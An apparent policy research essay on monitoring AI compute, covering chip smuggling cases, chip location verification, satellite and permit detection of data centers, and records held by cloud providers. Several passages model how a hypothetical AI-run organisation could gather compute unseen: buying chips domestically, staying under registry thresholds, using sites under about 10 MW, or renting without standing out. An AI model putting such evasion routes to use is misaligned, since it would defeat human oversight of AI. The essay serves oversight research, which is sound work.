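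The Supermicro case shows the difference in scale. US prosecutors accuse several people at the company of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically place $510 million worth in China, all from April and May 2025, but they allege that most of the servers ended up there. They say the front company had no capacity to store or use so many servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on shipments to it long before the case became public. These were still allegations when Epoch AI counted them.

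Customs checks do catch some shipments. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport opened a consignment of supposedly ordinary computer parts and found 72 AI servers, worth about $13 million and awaiting re-export, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The sales in the Supermicro indictment were worth about 190 times as much.

Border records also don't show where goods go next. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said the police had acted on a tip-off (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). He did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia, and Singapore had to ask the Malaysian and US governments for help (Fortune, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip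 shipments*, 2025).

By July 2026, the investigation had led to further charges, including fraud and money laundering, against four people and four companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). As in the Khan case, the documents came after a person raised suspicions.

### Megaspeed

Trade records played a larger part in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. It rents out AI chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, and its customers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Serving Chinese customers remotely was not necessarily illegal, but sending the most advanced chips to China without a licence was.

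The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used ImportGenius, a commercial database of trade records, to trace nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Most of the chips had come from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. Bloomberg then used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to total Megaspeed's imports between 2023 and November 2025. It found at least 136,000 processors worth $4.6 billion, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

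Nvidia had also been inspecting Megaspeed's sites. There it catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. That left some 50,000 unaccounted for. Such a gap can be innocent, since a company may store new hardware until a building is ready. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and that they held the missing hardware, but gave no number.

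Later reporting made that answer harder to accept. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia had told US officials it visited eight data center operators, and that two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through other hardware companies was 50,000 too low. If that is right, the dominant designer of AI chips did not know how many of its own chips one large customer had bought. The concentration that Sastry and colleagues describe is real, but it did not give anyone a complete record of sales.

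The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after the department's monitoring turned up suspicious activity, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Officials noticed that the company's imports did not fit the capacity of its disclosed data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents did an end-use check with Singaporean police and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang.

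Whatever route they took, chips kept reaching Megaspeed after Nvidia's ban and a visit from inspectors. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records that Stanciuc cites from Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia says that its ban never lapsed and that the Commerce Department has let it send Megaspeed parts and replacements.

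Accounts of what happened next differ. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a Justice Department request and notes that no charges against either company had been reported as of 11 November 2026. Six days later, the two departments said the Justice Department had taken the lead in a criminal investigation. They also complained of inaccurate reporting but didn't specify which reports they meant.

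Singapore has been investigating suspected false declarations about servers since February 2025. A year later, its police concluded they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). They warned her for playing down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore barred her from returning. The company says it takes export controls seriously and has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

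*Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Bloomberg located one rack of GB300 chips at a Shanghai data center with links to Huang and traced it to the server maker Gigabyte. This time the trace was financial, because a company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Shuoyao describes its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. The public still does not know where most of the 50,000 chips went.

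Megaspeed is nonetheless stronger evidence for the value of paperwork than Khan's network was. Reporters who could not compel disclosure found a gap of about 50,000 chips, worth about $1.7 billion, Epoch AI estimates, between what the company had imported and what it had installed. The import figure came from customs, and the installed figure existed only because the seller had sent people to count the chips and had shared the results with US officials.

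### What public records alone can show

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, tried to follow restricted Nvidia chips without any inspection results. In Chinese government records, its analysts found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data from Southeast Asia, they found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They also used company registers to piece together the complex ownership of Megaspeed, whose owners may have ties to China.

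These amounts are tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it examined only six months of government records and counted only chips that a document named. A shipment declared as computer parts would not turn up in such a search. The method works well for finding specific buyers and routes but poorly for measuring the total trade.

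It also works best on buyers who aren't hiding. In November 2026 reporters found procurement records showing that a university with close ties to the Chinese military had bought Nvidia's H200 chips the month before, despite being on a US blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). CNN soon counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported such purchases, as Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) relays. Unlike private companies, these universities are public bodies that publish tenders, and they had little reason to conceal at home purchases that broke American rules.

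### Checking where a chip is

Customs records go out of date as soon as someone moves the goods. Location verification would provide newer evidence from the chip itself. In the version that uses timed signals, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it. The server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

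The owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai could never answer a Singaporean server in less than 38 milliseconds, and any faster reply proves that the chip is somewhere else. A slow or missing reply gives an inspector a reason to visit, though it isn't proof that the chip has moved. CNAS proposed in 2025 that owners outside the United States should have to prove periodically that their chips were not in China.

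The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips abroad. The department could choose timed signals, but it could also settle for inspections or company statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company statements would have the same weakness as the end-user statements in the Khan case. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls the inspections "periodic", and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

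Opinions differ on whether timed signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

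The bill is close to passing. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to fold it and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December they won the consent of the last committee chairman they needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Nvidia has not waited for Congress. A few days before 3 December, it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

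### Chips bought at home

Suppose an American company whose AI systems make most of its decisions orders 10,000 chips from an American server maker and installs them in Texas. The server maker may have imported the machines, but its customs declaration need not name the eventual customer, and the buyer files no declaration. The buyer needs no export licence, so it makes no end-user statement and gets no end-use check. The Chip Security Act would not apply either, because the text Rehman quotes covers chips exported or transferred abroad.

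Most of the other proposals for better records have the same gap. CNAS wanted companies to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security when they export controlled chips or when chips abroad change owners. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harithas proposed certified distributors, approved shippers and digital waybills, with an alert if a shipment fails to arrive. Certified distributors might keep better records of domestic sales too, but the alerts would help only with chips that go missing in transit.

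The Texas purchase does leave records. The server maker has the order, the invoice, the delivery address and perhaps a warranty for each machine. The chip designer may know less, as Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's purchases suggests. If the buyer borrowed against the chips, the lender has a description of them and, in the United States, has usually filed a public notice of its claim. That notice may be the only one of these documents that a journalist can look up, and it won't exist if the buyer paid from its own funds.

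A government can demand the rest, but it needs legal grounds. Commerce Department investigators could ask Nvidia about Megaspeed because they suspected an export violation. They would have no such suspicion about the Texas company. A supplier might still notice something odd, such as an order far too large for the buyer's apparent business. One $120 million order led Nvidia's staff to inspect the site, according to a news report that Epoch AI quotes. But they were checking whether the equipment was properly installed, and the Texas company's equipment would be.

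A registry like the one Sastry and colleagues discussed could fill part of this gap if it covered domestic owners, but it would have to record thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong. Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute oversight can expose private and commercially sensitive information, and they recommend exempting small amounts of compute. An organisation that bought slowly, or through several subsidiaries, might stay under the threshold a government chose.

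Reporters found a mismatch between the chips Megaspeed had bought and the chips it could show. Even a complete registry would not reveal such a mismatch at a drifted organisation that bought its chips lawfully and ran them at its own address, because every chip would be at the location listed on the invoice.

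## Can outsiders see data centers and their power supply?

The 10,000 chips in the Texas example would need a building, about 14 megawatts (MW) of electricity and cooling equipment. An outsider with no right to see the invoice can still look at the building from above, and local governments often publish some of the paperwork for it.

### What a large site shows

Construction starts with cleared land, which shows up even in the free, coarse images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Once the roof is on, an analyst needs sharper commercial images to tell the building from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together identify an AI data center:

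- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, in rows along the walls.
- A substation, where electricity arrives from the grid and transformers reduce its voltage.

A warehouse the size of a data center has only trucks and loading bays around it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts can recognise most of a data center's distinguishing features at 50 centimetres per pixel, but they need 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on a cooling unit.

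In the United States a developer typically also needs building, water and air-quality permits. The air permit is often the most informative. It covers diesel generators because they pollute, and the application gives their number and size and may include the address, the owner and blueprints. Many local governments put these documents online, but practice varies within the United States and even more abroad. The developer must also request a grid connection from a utility, so the utility learns how much power the developer wants. The public learns this only if someone announces it, as the grid operator MISO did for large new customers in 2024.

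Heat can show whether a finished site is running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal satellite images can reveal a site starting up days or weeks before any announcement, but SatVu sells these images and so has an interest in making the claim. Drones with thermal cameras can also detect the heat from closer range.

Satellite images can also help check a company's claims. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges in its study that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It also cautions that satellite images are much better for following a known construction site than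 for finding an unknown one.

### Counting fans to estimate compute

Epoch AI's researchers usually get their first lead from news reports, company announcements or social media. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of cleared land. They recognised the buildings there as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

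They then estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to the computers' power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

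At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model converted this into 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

To estimate how many chips a site has, they divide its power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and network. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the site's owner was buying about three months earlier.

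The cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures the researchers had for comparison. But they had adjusted the model using those same figures, so it may do worse at a new site. A more cautious calculation suggests that 80 percent of their estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. When the researchers treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

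Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Some of the rest is at sites under 100 MW, which often attract no news coverage. Some may be in buildings with few outward signs of the computing inside. Amazon's standard data center design has no obvious fans outside, but a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Few of these owners are trying to hide their sites, so the same methods would probably find a smaller share of sites that were deliberately hidden.

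### The turbines in Memphis

In June 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data center called Colossus in South Memphis, Tennessee. The company sought no tax incentives, so government bodies had no occasion to review the project, and some officials learned of it from the news, according to ProPublica. Until the site had a large enough grid connection, xAI powered its chips with gas turbines.

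The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, had the site photographed from the air in the spring of 2025 and counted 35 turbines. Local officials said only 15 were running. Idle and working turbines look much alike in ordinary photographs, but thermal images showed nearly all 35 in operation, according to the center's *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025). None of the turbines had an air permit, and county officials maintained that the turbines didn't need one.

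In early May, the Memphis chamber of commerce's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* said the company was removing the turbines because a new substation supplied 150 MW from the grid. About half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready. The Federation of American Scientists credits public complaints instead, but both probably played a part.

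The county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. The NAACP (2025), a civil rights organisation, appealed the permit with a local group. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines, which was within the permitted number.

By then the company was also bringing turbines to Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to power a second data center called Colossus 2. It eventually had 27 there, still on trailers. Mississippi's regulator considered them mobile and temporary, and so exempt from permits. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its long-standing view that such turbines do need permits. Nearly two weeks later, Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used a thermal drone to find 15 of them running. Public records obtained by the newsroom showed xAI had used 18 since November.

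In *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee complained some months later that the EPA had still taken no action. The NAACP sued in April 2026. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

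In Memphis, outsiders used a chartered aircraft and a thermal camera to correct an official account, which no customs clerk did in the Khan case. But xAI had promoted Colossus as the world's largest AI supercomputer, so the outsiders did not have to find the site. They could also check the images against a permit rule. If xAI had obtained permits for 35 turbines, the same images would have shown a lawful power station. The images helped to start a legal fight, but 19 months after the Memphis flight no court had yet decided whether xAI must pay a penalty or install pollution controls in Southaven.

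### How small a site can be and still stand out

Whether a less famous site would attract attention depends on its power use. A reasonable estimate is about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other overheads. Colossus had about 200,000 AI chips and an expected grid supply of 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, although Google uses its own chips there. That is 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 1.4 after multiplying by 1.2 for overheads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts each.

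The table applies that figure to four sizes of site. The costs are based on Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. The counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, as cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| H100s | Power | Approximate cost | Data centers of similar size or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | $4.2 billion | No separate estimate |
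| 10,000 | 14 MW | $420 million | 335 to 1,325 (above 10 MW) |
| 760 | 1 MW | $32 million | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | $4 million | 10,000 to 30,000 (above 0.1 MW) |

These counts cover data centers of every kind and predate much of the AI building boom, so the number of large sites must be higher now.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the smaller sites are harder to recognise because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but produce enough heat to need large chillers or an array of cooling towers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container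 with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test, of a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Four sites are very few, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that an intelligence agency might do better. This evidence suggests that data centers become hard to recognise below about 10 MW, or about 7,000 H100s.

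The number of H100-equivalents that fit in a 10 MW site will grow as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW of IT power by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. With the same overhead, a 10 MW site could then hold about 19,000. Packing more power into each rack may make cooling harder to conceal, but this won't help an analyst much if the whole site is small.

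### Tracking chips or buildings

Researchers who study how countries might verify an agreement on AI disagree about how much to rely on finding data centers. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips from the factory onwards, mainly because separate data centers can work together to train one model. A government that needed 100,000 H100s could divide them among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, too little to attract attention. If splitting up the work added 30 percent to the cost, they say, a government determined to cheat could afford it. The 30 percent is an illustration, since nobody has measured the added cost at that scale.

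They also point out that most data centers have little to do with AI. In 2024, more than 80 percent of the industry's power went to other work. Inspectors checking every site above 5 MW would have to visit hundreds or thousands of buildings, including some that run classified government networks, and would still be looking for AI chips once inside. Those chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so it is easier to start counting there.

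Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more hopeful about buildings. They propose looking for undeclared data centers in visible and infrared images and in electricity data, because computing and energy use are closely related. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining images with inspections of suspect sites and with records from companies that supply other specialised data center parts. An image then only has to justify a visit, which is a much lower standard than proof, but a 6 MW site may have no feature that would justify one.

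The newer work mostly supports Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the amount of compute that matters falls, finding hidden sites is the first part of an agreement to become unworkable. They do not rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected if its owner actively conceals it. Some researchers have considered whether data centers could be hidden on the seabed, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build there at the scale frontier training requires.

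Chip tracking has a gap, however, because it works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips are part of the problem. Finding chips that are already missing means finding the buildings they are in.

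The dispute matters less for an AI-run organisation than for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart were writing about governments, and mention that a navy could power a hidden cluster with the reactors it builds for ships. A company has to deal with a utility and a planning office, and Scher and Thiergart concede that watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation. But their argument also concerns large training runs. An organisation that only wanted to run existing models would need far fewer chips, and nothing about a 1 MW building would suggest what was inside.

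### Waiting for power

Large data centers now compete for electricity as well as chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data center projects and found that the time it takes to get power matters more than any other factor.

A data center developer can usually apply to only one local utility. That utility has to know where the site is and how much power it needs, and it can refuse the request. Utilities sometimes disclose this information. In May 2025, Memphis's utility disclosed that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150 MW. It had earlier published a satellite image with the substations marked.

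A refusal does not necessarily stop the project. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes how a utility told the developer Vantage that it would have to wait many years for a connection. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines, which run day and night. Cleanview found six more self-powered projects in satellite images and expected such sites to total 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Developers often choose gas because it is fairly cheap, available all day and quick to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

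A data center that avoids the grid by running its own turbines creates new evidence. Turbines are noisy, hot and visible from the air, and in most places they need an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center learned from a technical document, prepared by xAI's consultants ahead of a permit application, that the company was considering another 40 to 90 turbines in Memphis. Those turbines could have generated up to 1.56 gigawatts.

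A shortage of turbines or transformers might add another chokepoint at the manufacturer. If customers must wait years, the manufacturer has a list of who wants large amounts of power and can choose whom to supply first. But it will mainly want to know whether a customer can pay. The order reveals little about the buyer's purpose, because a turbine does the same job for a data center as for a factory. Outsiders are unlikely to see the list unless a government requires manufacturers to report large orders.

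Small sites need none of this special equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a load of 100 kilowatts is typical of mid-sized commercial customers, of which there are millions. A utility would have no reason to single one out. A growing organisation could add such sites one at a time, or avoid construction by moving into a data center that already has power.

### Owners and tenants

Organisations that need a lot of compute often rent it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all of them except Meta are major cloud companies that rent some of it out. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from companies like these.

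An analyst who identifies a building as Microsoft's may therefore still not know who uses the computers inside. Epoch AI's researchers say they sometimes cannot tell who uses a site, or how much of it, because cloud companies and their customers often keep their arrangements secret. Even for Omaha, where Google owns the chips, they list Google DeepMind as the user but mark this as speculative.

Measuring a building's electricity use more closely would help only a little. Baker and colleagues think the pattern of power use might show whether the operator is developing a model or running one for customers. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if the operator is trying to disguise the work. Measuring electricity use would not reveal who the customers are or what they want.

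A new tenant may not change the building. If an AI-run organisation took over 10,000 chips from a departing customer, the site would need no extra fans, generators or permits, and a satellite image taken the next day would look the same.

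## What record does rented compute leave, and who holds it?

When a new customer takes over 10,000 chips in a data center, the building looks the same from above, but the cloud provider opens an account and starts keeping records. A company loses track of an inverter once it ships, but a cloud provider keeps its chips, so it can measure how a customer uses them throughout the rental and cut off access at any time. Rentals should therefore be easier to monitor than shipments of centrifuge parts, but only the provider can do this monitoring, and it mostly looks at the data it needs for billing.

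### What the provider can see

Suppose a company rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. It gives the provider a name, an address and a way to pay, and for an order of this size it probably negotiates a contract with a salesperson. After that, the provider's systems generate most of the record, because the provider needs it to calculate the bill and keep the machines running.

| Record | What the provider can learn from it | How it can mislead |
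|---|---|---|
| Account details | Who signed up | The customer may be a reseller or a shell company |
| Payment | Who pays | Someone may be paying on the real user's behalf |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer can have done | Hard to falsify, since the provider measures it |
| Internet addresses used to log in | Roughly where the users are | A virtual private network can make them appear to be elsewhere |
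| Volume of network traffic | Whether the chips mostly exchange data with one another or with the outside world | The customer can add fake traffic |
| Power use and load | How hard and how steadily the chips work | The customer can add pauses or pointless work |
| The customer's code and data | What the work is for | The provider usually doesn't look, and the customer may have encrypted them |

The chip type and hours allow a simple calculation:

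Operations performed = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

An H100's TPP of 15,800 corresponds to about 988 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A thousand H100s running for 30 days can therefore perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a limit the provider can calculate from its own invoice. At 40 percent of peak speed, which is respectable for a large training job, they would perform about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the short-lived US control on model weights applied.

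*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can also work out what type of job a customer is running, largely from information they already have and without reading anything confidential. Training a large model keeps a big group of chips busy for weeks, and the chips exchange far more data with one another than with the internet. When a customer runs a finished model for its users, requests come in from outside and typically rise and fall with the working day.

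A provider can know the type and amount of computing a customer does without knowing its purpose. A model for designing drugs and a model for writing fraudulent emails could produce the same traffic and the same bill. To tell them apart, the provider would have to read the customer's code or data. According to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Tan (2026), providers have the technical ability to monitor what their customers run but generally say that they do not, partly to protect privacy. They also have a commercial reason not to, because a bank would be unlikely to rent from a company that read its files. Some chips, including the H100, can encrypt a customer's work while it runs, which leaves the provider with only measurements such as traffic and the amount of computing used.

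An AI-run organisation would probably use most of its rented compute to run existing models. It would look to its provider like a busy firm that uses AI, and the provider already has plenty of customers like that.

### How rentals have come to light

The best-known public evidence about rented chips came from the buyers' own tender documents. In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tenders that Chinese institutions had posted in public databases over the previous year. It found that at least 11 state-linked entities had sought access to restricted US technology or cloud services (*Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, republished by VOA). Four of them named Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, but had gone through Chinese intermediaries.

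Shenzhen University, for example, paid 200,000 yuan ($27,996) for an AWS account with access to servers containing Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through a company called Yunda Technology, and the tender did not specify the project. The purchase was small, enough to rent 760 H100s for less than a day at about $37 a chip.

A branch of the University of Science and Technology of China asked for much more, 500 servers with eight A100s each. An A100 scores about 5,000 TPP, so the order came to roughly 20 million TPP. A computing center in Hefei won the contract, but the procurement document did not name the cloud provider behind it, and Reuters could not identify it. Reuters also could not establish whether every planned purchase went ahead. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, had announced that it would spend 184,000 yuan on AWS services but later said it had not done so.

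AWS may have known less about some of these customers than anyone who read the tenders. If Yunda opened the account, AWS's records could have shown a technology company with a modest bill and no sign of a university. An intermediary can hide the end user of rented compute, as the trading companies in Dubai did for Khan's shipments. But AWS could still measure activity on the account, whereas Khan's suppliers could not monitor their goods after shipping them.

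Reuters could find these purchases because public institutions, unlike private companies, publish tenders, and because the buyers had little to hide. Renting restricted chips was legal, and AWS said it complied with all applicable US laws.

Larger rentals have come to light in other ways. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. The Chinese technology company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Deals of this size involve bankers, landlords and shareholders, some of whom talk to reporters or have to disclose what they know, but no such people are involved when a customer spends $28,000.

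### Estimating the total

Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. The most careful attempt to bound the amount, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), puts it between about 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents.

King calculated the upper bound by starting with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the main chip companies sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million, and subtracting the chips that cloud companies had set aside for the leading American AI developers left about 11 million. A closer look at the smaller buyers reduced the figure to 9 million. That 9 million covers all the chips that anyone could rent, including those that American hospitals and European banks were using, so the true figure for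 China must be far lower.

The lower bound is the total of the rentals that journalists and companies had reported. King thinks the true figure is probably close to that total if the reports are accurate. According to King, the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a figure of about 1 million in a simulation, which would raise the compute available to Chinese companies by at least 80 percent.

King's upper bound for renting is about 13 times the lower one, while the top of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is only five or six times the bottom. The two ranges mean different things, so their widths can't be used to compare how much outsiders know about renting and smuggling. Epoch AI's researchers believe there is a 90 percent chance that the true number lies inside their interval. King's bounds have no probability attached. The lower bound is a count of known cases and the upper bound is the size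 of the whole market, so the range would be wide even if King had a good idea of the answer.

Outsiders had to use press reports and guesswork to estimate the totals for both smuggling and rentals. Smugglers falsify documents and risk prison, but these rentals were mostly lawful, and a provider had an exact record of the chips and hours for each one. King did not know of any provider that shared its figures with the public or the US government.

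ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's AI industry would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute. Researchers who also know how many chips are in China can treat any demand those chips can't meet as a sign of renting abroad. The estimate nearly matched a colleague's count of supply, though the two had not compared numbers beforehand. But the author admits to a good deal of guessing and says both figures could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The method might work for a country with a large AI industry, but it could not pick out one company, whose needs would be too small to show up in the estimate.

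### Know-your-customer checks

If providers hold the best records, a government could require them to ask customers better questions and report some of the answers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a seller to establish who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it and what it wants the service for. Banks have long had to follow such rules.

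In Egan and Heim's scheme, the duty would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would adjust as the technology changed. Providers would verify large customers, keep records and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim see two advantages over controlling chip sales. A provider can limit how much compute a customer gets, whereas a chip, once sold, can run without limit. A provider can also suspend access at any time. It therefore has both of the powers Farrell and Newman describe, to see transactions and to stop them, and unlike most end-use inspectors it can use them while the purchase is under way.

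*Governing Through the Cloud* would extend providers' role beyond identifying customers and keeping records. Providers would also protect customers' models from theft, verify claims about what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. For example, a developer might have to declare a training run to a regulator, and the provider could then confirm its size from chip-hours. The paper accepts that this is in tension with confidentiality, and that a scheme in one country would have limited effect if customers could rent in another.

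The US Commerce Department proposed a version of these checks in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. It would also have allowed the commerce secretary to ban particular customers. The department had not finalised the rule when Reuters published its review later that year. In January 2025 a new administration revoked the executive order that had called for the training reports. The rule appears never to have taken effect, since Tan still described the cloud as largely unregulated in May 2026.

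### The rule of November 2026

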